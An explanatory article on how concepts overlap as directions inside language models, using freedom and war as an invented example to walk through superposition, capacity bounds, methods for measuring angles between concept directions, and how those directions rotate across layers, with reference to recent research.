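# Interference between concepts inside language models, and how it is resolved

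## How two concepts come to share the same space

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its intermediate results are vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Many human-recognisable ideas, such as a landmark, a language or a mood, seem to correspond to particular directions in the space of those vectors. That space has far fewer perpendicular directions than the model has ideas to represent separately, so some directions overlap. When two concepts overlap and one is active, a reading of the other picks up part of it. Interference is the change that one active concept causes in the reading or use of another.

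Freedom and war are a convenient example because people write about them together, weigh them against each other, and sometimes treat them as opposites. All numbers given for this pair are invented.

### The parts of the model

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) follow a single token through the network. An embedding step turns the token into a vector that holds a rough, context-free version of its meaning. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to.

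The stream passes through a stack of blocks, each with two parts. An attention layer brings in information from earlier positions, so "water" and "mud" can move the reading of "bank" towards a riverbank. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately, combining what attention brought in and adding associated information from its own weights. Both parts add to the stream rather than overwriting it, although a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative. Finally, a linear map called the unembedding turns the vector into one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

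### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that the activation vector is, to a good approximation, a weighted sum of directions:

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρₙ(x)wₙ

Here h(x) is the activation vector for a text x, each w is the direction of one property, and each ρ(x) measures how strongly the text has that property. If freedom and war fit the hypothesis, the vector for a passage about a war of independence has a large freedom component added to a large war component.

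Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, split the idea into two claims. The first is that a network's representations break down into parts that make sense independently, and the second is that each part corresponds to a direction. Their best-known evidence comes from earlier work on word embeddings, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". They also expected networks to use directions because most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so the next layer can pick out a direction in one step, while a nonlinear code would take several.

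In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) cites more recent evidence from chat models. Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in the residual stream that predicted whether a model would refuse a request. Adding or subtracting this direction turned refusal on or off.

In this literature, a feature is a unit of information that the model itself represents, though Elhage and colleagues tried three definitions and were not strongly attached to any of them. A feature may not match a human concept, so a direction that separates texts about freedom from other texts could be a blend of several features, such as political liberty, release from prison and being free of charge, rather than a single one.

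### More features than dimensions

A space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition means storing more than d features by letting their directions overlap. Others had already speculated about it when Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022 to show it happening in networks small enough to inspect completely.

Their inputs were synthetic. Each entry of an input vector x stood for one feature, zero most of the time and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezed x into fewer dimensions with a matrix W, then tried to rebuild it as

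x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where b is a learned offset and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, so anyone can look at the trained matrix and see how the features lie.

The network had two dimensions in which to represent five features. When the features were usually active, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

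Representing a feature lowers a network's error, but overlap with other features raises it by an amount that grows with the square of the dot product between their directions. In a purely linear network, once the dimensions run out, the error from overlap always outweighs the benefit of representing another feature. A ReLU can make overlap worthwhile because, when only one feature is active, it removes the error from negative interference, and a negative offset does the same for small positive interference. Rarer features also interfere less often because they are less likely to be active together.

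Collisions still lose information. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. Red, green and blue lie at 120 degrees to one another in a plane, so three features share two dimensions. A dark red with red at 1/3 then has the same vector as a salmon with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3 each. Allowing at most two of the colours at a time removes the ambiguity, but salmon can then no longer be represented.

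Later work defines superposition more precisely. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adopts a definition from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026). A set of features is in superposition if every feature's direction has a non-zero dot product with at least one other in the set, and if a single decoding procedure can recover all of them to within a stated tolerance. By design, the definition does not depend on individual neurons. If two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions still do not overlap and no information is lost.

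### What overlap does to a reading

Suppose the concept directions for freedom and war are vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.3. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so 0.3 corresponds to about 72.5 degrees. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose also that a passage produces an activation equal to 1.0 times the freedom vector plus 0.8 times the war vector.

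The simplest way to read a concept is to take the dot product of the activation with the concept's direction. For freedom this gives 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.24, and for war it gives 0.8 + 1.0 × 0.3 = 1.10. Both readings are too high, by 24% for freedom and by 37.5% for war, the weaker concept.

| Invented case | Freedom reads | War reads |
|---|---|---|
| Both active, cosine 0.3 | 1.24 | 1.10 |
| Both active, cosine 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
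| Both active, cosine −0.3 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Only war active, cosine 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.80 |

The last row may be the most troublesome in practice, because the simple reading detects freedom in a passage that has nothing to do with it. A negative cosine causes the opposite error, hiding part of what is there. With only two concepts, these errors come from the simple reading and not from lost information, since anyone who knows both directions can solve for the true values.

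The invented angle is close to the 72 degrees between neighbouring directions in the toy models' pentagon. Levine calculates that when two neighbours are both fully active, the reading of each is 1.31 instead of 1.

### How much overlap a model has to accept

Levine estimates that each layer has thousands of dimensions, while there are millions of distinct concepts to represent. The concepts can still fit if their directions only have to be *nearly* perpendicular, because the number of such directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

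Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, turned this into bounds. Write n for the number of features, d for the number of dimensions, k for the largest number of features active at once, and ε for the largest error allowed in any reading. (Papers in this field swap these letters freely.) If features are stored linearly and each must also be readable by a single dot product, then

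d = O_ε(k² log n) is enough, and

d = Ω_ε((k² / log k) · log(n/k)) is necessary.

O and Ω leave out constant factors, which here depend on ε. The lower bound applies when ε is larger than √5 · k^1.5 / √n, which is about 0.07 for a million features with ten active. If any decoding method is allowed, an older result from compressed sensing (the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) lowers the sufficient d to O(k log(n/k)).

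The number of dimensions needed grows slowly with the total number of features, but much faster with the number active at once. The proof of the upper bound picks directions at random, and its formula shows how many dimensions are enough. With about 6,450 dimensions, a million random directions have a 99% chance of having every pairwise cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. For ten million directions, about 7,370 dimensions are enough. Errors from several active features add up, so guaranteeing an error under 0.5 with ten active features requires cosines below 0.05, which takes about 25,800 dimensions for a million directions. With twenty active features, it takes roughly 103,000.

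These guarantees hold for every possible combination of k features, which is stricter than a language model requires, since most combinations never occur in text. The bounds show that linear storage has ample room, but they do not give the number of features in any particular model.

A cosine of 0.3 between freedom and war looks large for a space of 6,450 dimensions. Shi and colleagues use the Welch bound for the overlap that no arrangement of directions can avoid. With a million directions (n) in 6,450 dimensions (d), the largest cosine, ignoring its sign, must be at least √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))), or about 0.012. Lack of room alone would therefore not force freedom and war to overlap by 0.3.

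### Why some concepts overlap more than they must

Prieto and colleagues propose that the extra overlap comes from correlations between words in the text. The features in the original toy experiments were mostly independent of one another. They trained a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, on lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in each chunk of Wikipedia text. The network gave overlapping directions to words that occur together. This overlap helped it rebuild the lists, because when "December" is present, part of its signal counts towards "Christmas", which is probably present too. Under strong compression, words formed clusters by meaning. The clusters weakened when the network had more dimensions and returned when training penalised large weights, since sharing directions lets the network use smaller weights.

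On this account, freedom and war might overlap because so many texts mention both. But the opposite pattern can also produce overlap. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of interference. In structural interference, related features share dimensions because the relation matters. In incidental interference, features such as marine biology and abstract algebra share dimensions because they almost never appear together and so rarely disrupt each other. A cosine of 0.3 is compatible with either kind, and the obvious next check would be to count how often the two concepts co-occur. Prieto and colleagues' network also doesn't represent word order or context, so it shows what compression can do with realistic word statistics, but not how much of the overlap in a full language model has this cause.

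Overlapping directions do not always interfere. Garg and colleagues distinguish the vector that stores a feature from the probe vector that reads it. If the probe for freedom is perpendicular to the storage vector for war, war does not affect the freedom reading, however close the two storage vectors are. Garg and colleagues also construct a case in which all storage vectors point in almost the same direction and every feature remains readable, but this requires long vectors. When storage and probe vectors must all have length close to 1 and the errors must be small, each feature's storage and probe vectors are nearly identical, and the vectors of different features are nearly perpendicular.

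### Three meanings of "competing"

People may call two concepts competing because their directions overlap or because they favor different next words. For example, if the only candidates to complete "After ten years the country had won its" are "independence", with a logit of 2.0, and "war", with 1.5, softmax gives them probabilities of 62% and 38%. If a stronger freedom signal raises the logit of "independence" to 3.0, the probability of "war" falls to 18%, although its own logit has not changed. This would happen even if the two concept directions were perpendicular, because the probabilities must sum to one. Concepts with overlapping directions can also favor the same word, as freedom and war might both do for "liberation".

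Opposition in meaning is a separate relation, and it can depend on context. The dictionary opposite of war is peace, and that of freedom is something like captivity, but a speech can set freedom against war just as easily as it can present war as necessary for freedom. Ivanov and colleagues draw heads and tails as opposite arrows in a stylised example, but the toy models give a good reason not to assume that opposed meanings are generally represented this way. The exactly opposite pairs that Elhage and colleagues found formed among synthetic features that had no meanings.

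The words "war" and "peace" appear in the same books and treaties, so a network that arranges words by shared context could well place them close together even though they are opposites. This is an inference from Prieto and colleagues' findings on co-occurrence, and they did not measure antonyms.

### Doubts about the linear picture

The most concrete objection is that some features seem to need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues, whom both Prieto's and Ivanov's groups cite, found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles inside language models, and a circle needs two dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues argue that a method that returns seven separate day vectors loses the order of the days, such as Monday falling between Sunday and Tuesday.

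How much this weakens the case for single directions depends on what one counts as a feature. Prieto and colleagues obtained a circle of months from a network that gave each month its own single direction. The circle arose because neighbouring months share vocabulary, so a circle alone does not rule out single directions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues accept that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry, and add that sparse methods can still help to find it.

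Arditi and colleagues found a single direction for refusal. Ivanov's group cite a contrasting result from Prakash and colleagues, who traced refusal in the model Gemma2-2B-Instruct to 2,538 separate features and found that backup features became active when others were suppressed. Both results can hold if the single direction sums up many smaller ones. A "refusal direction" or a "freedom direction" would then be a useful summary whose parts may each overlap with war differently.

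Superposition is a working hypothesis. Ivanitskiy and colleagues see "ample evidence" of it in trained networks, while Beckmann and Queloz warn that it may yet be disproven and compare it to the caloric theory of heat, which was useful in its time but wrong. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their results from toy models apply to real networks. In practice, a single angle may not be enough to describe the overlap between freedom and war. If war occupies a plane, with civil war, cold war and price war at different points on it, then its overlap with freedom depends on which war the text is about.

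## Measuring the angle between two concepts

To measure the angle between freedom and war, a researcher has to estimate a direction for each from the model's activations. A common method is the difference of means, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. For this pair, the steps are:

1. Collect texts that express freedom and contrasting texts that do not. Do the same for war.
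2. Run every text through the model and record the residual stream at one chosen layer.
3. Average the recorded vectors over the chosen tokens of each text, then over all the texts in each group.
4. Subtract the contrast average from the concept average. This gives the two concept directions, v_F for freedom and v_W for war.
5. Divide each direction by its length and take the dot product of the results. This is the cosine, and its inverse cosine is the angle.

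In symbols, cos θ = (v_F · v_W) / (|v_F| |v_W|).

Suppose a model has only three dimensions. The freedom texts average (5, 3, 4), the war texts average (5, 4, 1), and a set of neutral texts averages (3, 2, 2). Subtracting the neutral average from the other two gives the concept directions, (2, 1, 2) for freedom and (2, 2, −1) for war. Each has length 3 and their dot product is 4, so the cosine is 4/9, or 0.44, and the angle is about 64 degrees. Without the subtraction, the cosine would have been 0.89 and the angle about 27 degrees, because all the texts have a lot in common.

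### Choosing the texts

The measured angle depends on which texts the researcher uses for contrast. If the researcher in the example contrasts war with peace instead, and the peace texts average (3, 2, 3), the war direction becomes (2, 2, −2) and its cosine with freedom falls to 0.19.

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Stories to Features* that a direction for calm, for example, largely follows the general scale from bad to good if it is measured against the average of many other emotions, most of them negative. It doesn't capture the specific contrast between calm and anxious. They therefore define each direction by a concept and a named opposite.

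They applied the difference of means to 1,036 such pairs in six models with 8 to 9 billion parameters each. The texts were 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, written by two other language models in five languages and ten genres. Matched stories share a setting and characters but express different sides of the contrast.

Matching matters because a difference of means also picks up anything else that differs between the groups. As an invented example, suppose war comes up in 40% of the freedom texts but only 10% of their contrast texts, and the true directions for freedom and war are perpendicular and of equal length. The estimated freedom direction then contains 0.3 times the war direction, so the cosine between them is 0.29 instead of 0, only because war comes up more often in the freedom texts.

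Vocabulary is another possible confound. Scherbakov and colleagues could usually distinguish the two sides of a pair using word counts alone. To test how much the directions depended on particular words, they replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side of ten pairs with fillers such as "thing" and "place", then extracted the directions again from Qwen3-8B. Eight of the ten new directions had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The lowest, for a pair about utilitarian persuasion, was 0.78. A freedom direction would probably change little if the word "freedom" were removed from the texts, but this is easy to check for each concept.

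The paper does not give an angle between freedom and war. Its appendix lists classes of concepts instead of all 1,036 pairs, including "Conceptions of Liberty" with five pairs and "Violence & Aggression Spectrum" with nine. We can't tell from the class names whether "freedom" or "war" is itself one of the concepts. The stories are public, so anyone could measure the angle between the closest equivalents to the two words.

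### Choosing the tokens and the layer

To measure a concept such as war, Scherbakov and colleagues averaged over all tokens after the first 50 in each story, rather than using only the word "war". At block 22 of Qwen3-8B, the concept's signal-to-noise ratio was highest on punctuation (2.16), followed by function words such as "the" (1.90) and content words (1.64). This fits the idea that a model collects the meaning of a passage at its punctuation marks.

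Several of the tests used the layer at which the directions best classified new stories, which was layer 22 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 22 of 42 in gemma-2-9b. Both directions in a comparison have to come from the same layer, and the angle between them may differ at another layer. The format of the text matters less. Presenting the same stories as plain text or in various chat formats gave directions with average cosines between about 0.90 and 0.98.

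### Checking the estimate against itself

The simplest test of an estimated direction is to split the texts in half, estimate it from each half, and measure the angle between the results. Scherbakov and colleagues report these median agreements:

| Texts behind each of the two estimates | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 8 stories per side | 0.39–0.47 | 62–67° |
| 128 stories per side | 0.91–0.93 | 22–24° |
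| 500 stories per side, both generators mixed | 0.994–0.995 | about 6° |
| 500 stories per side, a different generator for each estimate | 0.865–0.873 | 29–30° |

A direction can classify stories well and still give an inaccurate angle. When each direction was computed from only eight stories with the concept and eight without, it scored a new story with the concept above one without it 81% to 93% of the time. But two such directions for the same concept were more than 60 degrees apart.

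Sampling noise usually pushes the cosine between different concepts towards zero, because independent errors point in unrelated directions. If two estimates of the freedom direction have a cosine of r with each other, and so do two estimates of the war direction, the measured cosine between freedom and war is roughly r times the true one. At r = 0.43, a true cosine of 0.3 would be measured as about 0.13. Using the same contrast texts for both concepts can have the opposite effect, because any error in the average of those texts affects both concepts' directions.

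With enough texts, sampling noise becomes small compared with the distance between even very similar concepts. In Qwen3-8B, the direction for warmth versus coldness had a cosine of 0.943 with empathy versus indifference, 0.887 with emotional availability versus withdrawal, and 0.850 with care versus harm. Scherbakov and colleagues measured both the distance from each concept to its nearest neighbour and the estimated noise as the sine of an angle. For every concept in three models, the distance was more than 2.4 times the noise. They calculated the nearest-neighbour cosines between directions from separate halves of the stories, so that shared noise could not make two concepts look closer than they were.

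However, changing which model wrote the stories turned a typical direction by almost 30 degrees (last row of the table), which is more than the angle of about 19 degrees between warmth and empathy. The 2.4 ratio accounts for the noise from drawing more stories of the same kind, but not for the effect of changing the writer. If a new writer shifts neighbouring concepts in the same way, the angle between them could stay about the same, but a careful study of freedom and war would use more than one source of text and report the angle from each one.

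### What counts as a large cosine

The usual baseline is the cosine between random directions. If one unit vector lies along an axis and the other points in a random direction, their cosine is the second vector's coordinate on that axis. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the typical size of the cosine is 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.016. The invented cosine of 0.3 between freedom and war is about 19 times as large.

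Real concept directions are less spread out than random ones. Scherbakov and colleagues calculated that their 1,036 directions in Qwen3-8B behave as if they occupied only about 10.3 dimensions. This is an effective count, not a hard limit, since it takes 46 dimensions to capture 90% of the total squared length. The reciprocal of the effective count is the average squared cosine over all pairs of directions, so a typical pair has a cosine of about 0.31 in magnitude.

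The invented 0.3 would be unremarkable among those values. A better test for freedom and war is to measure many other pairs of concepts in the same way and see where this pair falls among them. The result also depends on which concepts are used for comparison. Scherbakov and colleagues picked concepts relevant to AI safety, many of which contrast good conduct with bad, and the angles between animals or professions might be spread differently.

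They also found that the pattern of angles was similar across model families. For each concept, they ranked the others by closeness, and the median correlation between different models' rankings was 0.987. All the models processed the same stories, so some of that agreement may come from the stories.

### How a shared component changes the angle

Two unrelated concepts can have a high cosine because both directions contain something general. Let u and w be perpendicular unit vectors, and let s be a third unit vector perpendicular to both. Add a component of size a along s to each, so that the vectors become u + as and w + as. Their dot product is now a², and each has a squared length of 1 + a², which gives

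cos θ = a² / (1 + a²).

At a = 0.5, the cosine is 0.2. At a = 1, it is 0.5, although the specific parts of the two concepts are still perpendicular.

In the 1,036-concept set, the largest shared component runs from bad to good and accounts for 23% to 25% of the total squared length in each of three models. To check this interpretation independently, Scherbakov and colleagues built a direction from the difference between five-star and one-star Amazon reviews. Its cosine with the average of all the concept directions was about 0.3 in the middle layers.

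Freedom usually sounds good and war bad, so this component would probably have opposite signs in the two directions. The formula then gives −a² / (1 + a²), or −0.2 at a = 0.5. A researcher could read that as evidence that a model treats freedom and war as opposites, when it reflects only that people like one and dislike the other.

Centring subtracts the average of many concept directions from each one, which removes whatever they all share equally. If a component along s varies in size or sign between concepts, projection can remove it by subtracting from each direction its own component along s. This isn't always right, because the removed component may help the model distinguish the concepts, as emotional tone may do for freedom and war.

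Centring also needs a large set of concepts. Subtracting the average of two directions leaves two opposite vectors, with a cosine of −1, whatever the original angle was. For n perpendicular unit vectors, centring changes every cosine from 0 to −1/(n − 1), which is −0.25 for five concepts and about −0.001 for 1,036. The same distortion affects scores that centre concepts within clusters.

### Signed and absolute cosines

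The sign of the cosine depends on the order of subtraction in each direction. If the cosine between freedom-minus-captivity and war-minus-peace is −0.3, then the cosine between freedom-minus-captivity and peace-minus-war is +0.3. These cosines correspond to angles of 107.5 and 72.5 degrees. Taking the absolute value of the cosine makes the angle 72.5 degrees in both cases.

Absolute cosines are enough to tell whether two concepts share dimensions. Predicting an error also requires the sign, which shows whether war would raise or lower the freedom reading. In random sets drawn from the 1,036 concepts, the average signed cosine was only about 0.07, because positive and negative values cancel, while the typical absolute value was about 0.31. An average signed cosine near zero is therefore poor evidence that a set of concepts doesn't overlap.

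### Planes and clouds instead of single arrows

If war occupies a plane, its overlap with freedom is the length of freedom's projection onto that plane. If freedom has cosines of 0.3 and 0.4 with two perpendicular directions in the plane, the overlap is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, larger than either cosine alone. The random baseline also rises with the number of dimensions. It is √(k/d) for a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, so a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has an overlap of about 0.16 with a 100-dimensional subspace.

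Another option is to compare the whole clouds of points that two sets of texts produce, instead of two directions. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, compared three pairs of topics this way, using 100 sentences per topic and two models, GPT-OSS-20B and the older BERT-large. They averaged the final-layer activations over each sentence, then divided the typical cosine distance between sentences from different topics by the typical distance within a topic. A ratio of 1 means no separation. They also used the clouds' covariance matrices to measure how much their shapes differ, with 0 meaning identical shapes.

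| Pair | Distance ratio, GPT-OSS / BERT | Shape difference, GPT-OSS / BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 / 1.487 | 1.238 / 1.267 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 / 1.505 | 1.268 / 1.195 |
| Hate speech and other tweets | 1.012 / 1.012 | 0.416 / 0.492 |

Ponde and colleagues conclude that separation weakens as the human distinction becomes less clear, and that it collapses for hate speech. The drop for hate speech is clear, but other results fit this conclusion less well. In BERT, the two branches of computer science were slightly further apart than computer science and Shakespeare. In GPT-OSS-20B, randomly relabelling the tweets produced a shape difference as large as the real one only 2.5% of the time, so many researchers would count the real difference as detectable. Style could also account for some of the separation in the academic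 pairs, because their sentences came from Wikipedia and academic texts, while all the tweets came from one collection.

A ratio near 1 also doesn't mean that a model has no direction for the distinction. Suppose two round clouds in 2,880 dimensions, the width of GPT-OSS-20B, have a standard deviation of 1 along every dimension and centres 5 units apart. The average distance between points in different clouds is then only about 0.2% larger than between points in the same cloud, because thousands of irrelevant dimensions contribute most of both distances. Each point's position along the line through the centres would still be enough to classify more than 99% of the points correctly. Real activations are not round clouds, but texts about freedom and texts about war could similarly overlap heavily and still be easy to tell apart, so a cloud comparison cannot replace a concept direction.

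### Is the ordinary cosine the right measure?

All of these calculations use the ordinary dot product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) points out that training gives no clear reason to prefer it.

A model's next-word probabilities depend on the dot products between its final activation vector, λ, and the unembedding vector, γ, of each word. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A, and every λ by the inverse of A's transpose, preserves these dot products and therefore the model's output, but it can change the angles between vectors. For example, if A leaves (1, 0) alone and moves (0, 1) to (0.5, 1), unembedding vectors that pointed in those two perpendicular directions end up about 63 degrees apart.

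Park and colleagues proposed using meaning to choose a measure. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and language qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A causal inner product is a replacement for the dot product that gives zero for every causally separable pair. They assumed that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, its value on one such concept says nothing about its value on the other. From this they derived a family of possible measures and used the simplest:

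⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how much they vary in each direction. Its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the whole vocabulary varies a lot. Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing among the members of the family.

They tested it on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, such as verb tense, male versus female, and English versus French. They estimated each concept's direction from the unembedding vectors of word pairs, then compared the absolute values of the directions' products. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, and related concepts formed visible blocks. To their surprise, the ordinary dot product showed some of the same structure, but it did worse in some cases. For example, it gave the contrast between common and rare words a large overlap with many concepts that should have been separate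 from it.

Applying this to freedom and war raises two difficulties. First, the formula is for unembedding vectors, while the procedure at the start of this section produces activation vectors. Activation vectors transform in the opposite way, so their formula uses Cov(γ) instead of its inverse. Even that formula applies only to the final layer, since Park and colleagues did not study intermediate layers. Second, separability requires words that change one concept and leave the other alone, and broad topics such as freedom and war rarely have four words that cover every combination.

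*Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whether the causal geometry helps transfer a concept direction from one language to another. The plain method finds the rotation that best aligns the two languages' vectors. The causal version first rescales each space using the covariance of the unembedding vectors. The control used fake covariance matrices that kept the real amounts of variation but assigned them to random directions. If the real directions carry useful meaning, the real matrices should do better than the fake ones.

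The real matrices did no better than the fake ones. Across 17 models and four language pairs, the causal version beat the plain rotation 50.3% of the time with the real matrices and 51.0% of the time with the fake ones, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.95). Both rates are close to the 50% expected by chance, so the causal version offered hardly any benefit over the plain rotation. Acharya and colleagues attribute any benefit to the general damping of high-variance directions.

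This is evidence against one use of the causal inner product, but it did not test the original claim that separable concepts are perpendicular within a single model. It also does not affect the algebra showing that the output probabilities do not determine the angles.

Acharya and colleagues found that concept directions taken from activations lay further towards the low-variance directions of the unembedding matrix than random directions did in 13 of the 17 models. Directions built from the unembedding vectors, as in Park and colleagues' experiment, leaned towards the high-variance directions in all four models tested. This is another reason to be careful when comparing angles from different studies, since the angle between freedom and war in the residual stream is not interchangeable with the angle between the same concepts in the output vocabulary. Within one of those spaces, the ordinary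 cosine is still a reasonable default, and at the final layer the causal version can be used to check whether the result depends on the choice of measure.

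## How the angle changes across layers and contexts

A measured angle belongs to one layer and one set of texts. Angular convergence is a fall in that angle from one layer, context or training stage to another. Over depth, it would appear as a falling curve of

θ(l) = arccos(u_F(l) · u_W(l)),

where u_F(l) and u_W(l) are the unit-length directions for freedom and war at layer l, estimated from the same texts at every layer.

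The measured angle can also fall when the relationship between the two concepts hasn't changed. The sampling noise described earlier pushes cosines towards zero, and early layers often give noisier directions. If two estimates of each concept's direction have a cosine of 0.5 at an early layer and 0.97 at a later one, a constant true cosine of 0.3 between the concepts is measured as 0.15 and then 0.29. The angle then seems to fall from 81 to 73 degrees. A component that many concepts share may also grow with depth, which would reduce the angles between unrelated concepts too. A convincing case that freedom and war move closer together would therefore need a fall in angle that remains after correcting for noise, is larger than the fall for most other pairs, and appears again with new texts.

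Even when two concept directions really converge, interference doesn't necessarily increase. If the angle between them falls from 120 to 90 degrees, the cosine goes from −0.5 to 0 and the overlap disappears.

### Turning together and turning towards each other

A concept's direction can change greatly between layers without changing its angle to another concept. If the same rotation R acts on the directions for freedom (u_F) and war (u_W), their dot product stays the same, since (Ru_F) · (Ru_W) = u_F · u_W. Both directions could end up perpendicular to where they started and still be 72.5 degrees apart. But if each turns only 10 degrees directly towards the other, the angle between them falls by 20 degrees, although each still has a cosine of 0.98 with its own earlier direction.

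The angle between two concepts cannot change by more than the sum of the angles by which each one turns. This limit is useful only when the individual turns are small, which is not the case in most models.

### How single concepts move

In two papers, James Henry, an independent researcher, followed individual concepts through the layers. The second version of each paper, from August 2026, corrects the first version and withdraws some of its claims.

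His basic measurement is a separation score, the distance between the average activations with and without a concept, divided by the typical spread within the two groups:

S(l) = ‖h̄₊(l) − h̄₋(l)‖ / √(½(tr Σ₊(l) + tr Σ₋(l)))

Here h̄₊ and h̄₋ are the two averages, and each tr Σ is the variance within a group, summed over all dimensions. The score is useful for comparing layers, but a concept with a low score can still be easy to detect. The two round clouds in the earlier example are almost perfectly separable, and their score is only 0.09.

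*The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) plots this score over depth and cuts the curve at the low points between its peaks, calling each stretch a Concept Allocation Zone. Across 35 models and seven concepts, the curve often had several peaks, so a concept could have several zones. The zones cover every layer by construction, so finding one is not evidence that its location is special. Two concepts can also share a zone without overlapping. For example, freedom and war could become detectable in the same layers while their directions remain perpendicular.

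The companion paper looks at direction. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, used 17 concepts, such as certainty, deception and threat severity, and 29 models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each concept, he took about 250 pairs of sentences and calculated the difference of means at the last token, separately at every layer. He describes the change from one layer to the next by its angular velocity:

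ω(l) = 1 − |u(l) · u(l−1)|

This is 0 if the direction doesn't change and 1 if it turns by 90 degrees. A complete reversal also gives 0 because of the absolute value.

The average cosine between the first and last layers of a zone was 0.285, a turn of about 73 degrees. To see how much of this could be noise, Henry compared estimates from separate halves of the sentence pairs at the same layer. Their average cosine was 0.970 in seven models. If a direction did not turn between layers, its cosine should be close to this value.

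The comparison somewhat exaggerates the turn, as Henry acknowledges, because he measured the floor at the layer where separation peaks and the signal is clearest, while directions at the start of a zone are noisier. For noise alone to produce 0.285, however, the cosine between two estimates of the starting direction would have to be only about 0.08. Noise therefore seems unlikely as a general explanation, though it may account for some concepts at a model's first layer, where the first zone always begins. The average also depends on where the zone boundaries fall, since directions have more room to turn in longer zones.

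### What the second version withdrew

In the first version, Henry claimed that a direction not only rotates but also settles at the end of its zone, and that the next layer, called the handoff layer, is an especially good place to find it.

Henry tested this with ablation, removing the part of each activation that lies along the concept's direction at chosen layers and measuring how much separation remained at the final layer. Removing the concept direction cut separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions, so the directions do carry the concept. Ablation at the handoff layers worked better than ablation at the peaks in 341 of 493 cases (69.2%).

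But handoff layers come later than peaks, which leaves a model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept. In the second version, Henry compared the handoff layers with an equal number of other layers at closely matched depths. Ablation worked better at the handoff layers in 263 of 493 cases, or 53.3%, which is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.456). Henry also withdrew the conclusion that an earlier control had confirmed the special role of settling, because that control had compared ablation at several layers with ablation at just one.

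He also withdrew the claim that a direction stays stable through the remaining layers. When a zone ended before the final layer, the direction at its end had an average cosine of 0.828 with the direction one layer later, which corresponds to a further turn of about 34 degrees.

Each of the 493 cases that Henry calls "pairs" combines one concept with one model (17 concepts × 29 models). The results describe single concepts and don't include the angle between any two, but they suggest when such an angle might change. Specificity typically reached its handoff layer about 61% of the way through a model, and threat severity at about 91%. If the direction for freedom settled early and the direction for war settled late, the angle between them could keep growing or shrinking while the war direction was still turning. Both directions have to come from the same layer, so taking each concept from its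 own best layer would not solve the problem.

### One rotation for the whole set

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) comes closer to answering whether concepts turn together. He trained nine small language models, each with 12 layers and 125 million parameters, and analysed the five that trained successfully. For each step between layers, he fitted one rotation to about 250,000 activation vectors from ordinary text, then applied it to a set of concept directions.

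The rotation predicted the directions at the next layer with an R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Assuming the directions stayed the same gave an R² of 0.76. The whole set turned by about 29 degrees per layer. Oskin fitted the rotation without using the concepts, so overfitting to them cannot explain the result.

If the rotation's R² were exactly 1, every angle between two concepts would be the same at the next layer. The remaining 0.07 allows some change, which can be roughly estimated. The squared distance between two unit vectors at an angle φ is 2 − 2cos φ. Predicting no movement leaves 0.24 unexplained, which corresponds to an angle of 28 degrees if R² measures squared distances between unit vectors. This is close to the 29 degrees that Oskin reports, so the assumption looks reasonable. The 0.07 left after the rotation corresponds to 15 degrees.

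A typical concept direction therefore ends up about 15 degrees from where the shared rotation would have put it. The effect on a pair depends on how the two leftover movements are related. For freedom and war, starting from the invented angle of 72.5 degrees, the possibilities include:

| Leftover movements of 15° each | Angle at the next layer |
|---|---|
| Directly towards each other | 42.5° |
| In unrelated directions | about 74° |
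| Directly away from each other | 102.5° |

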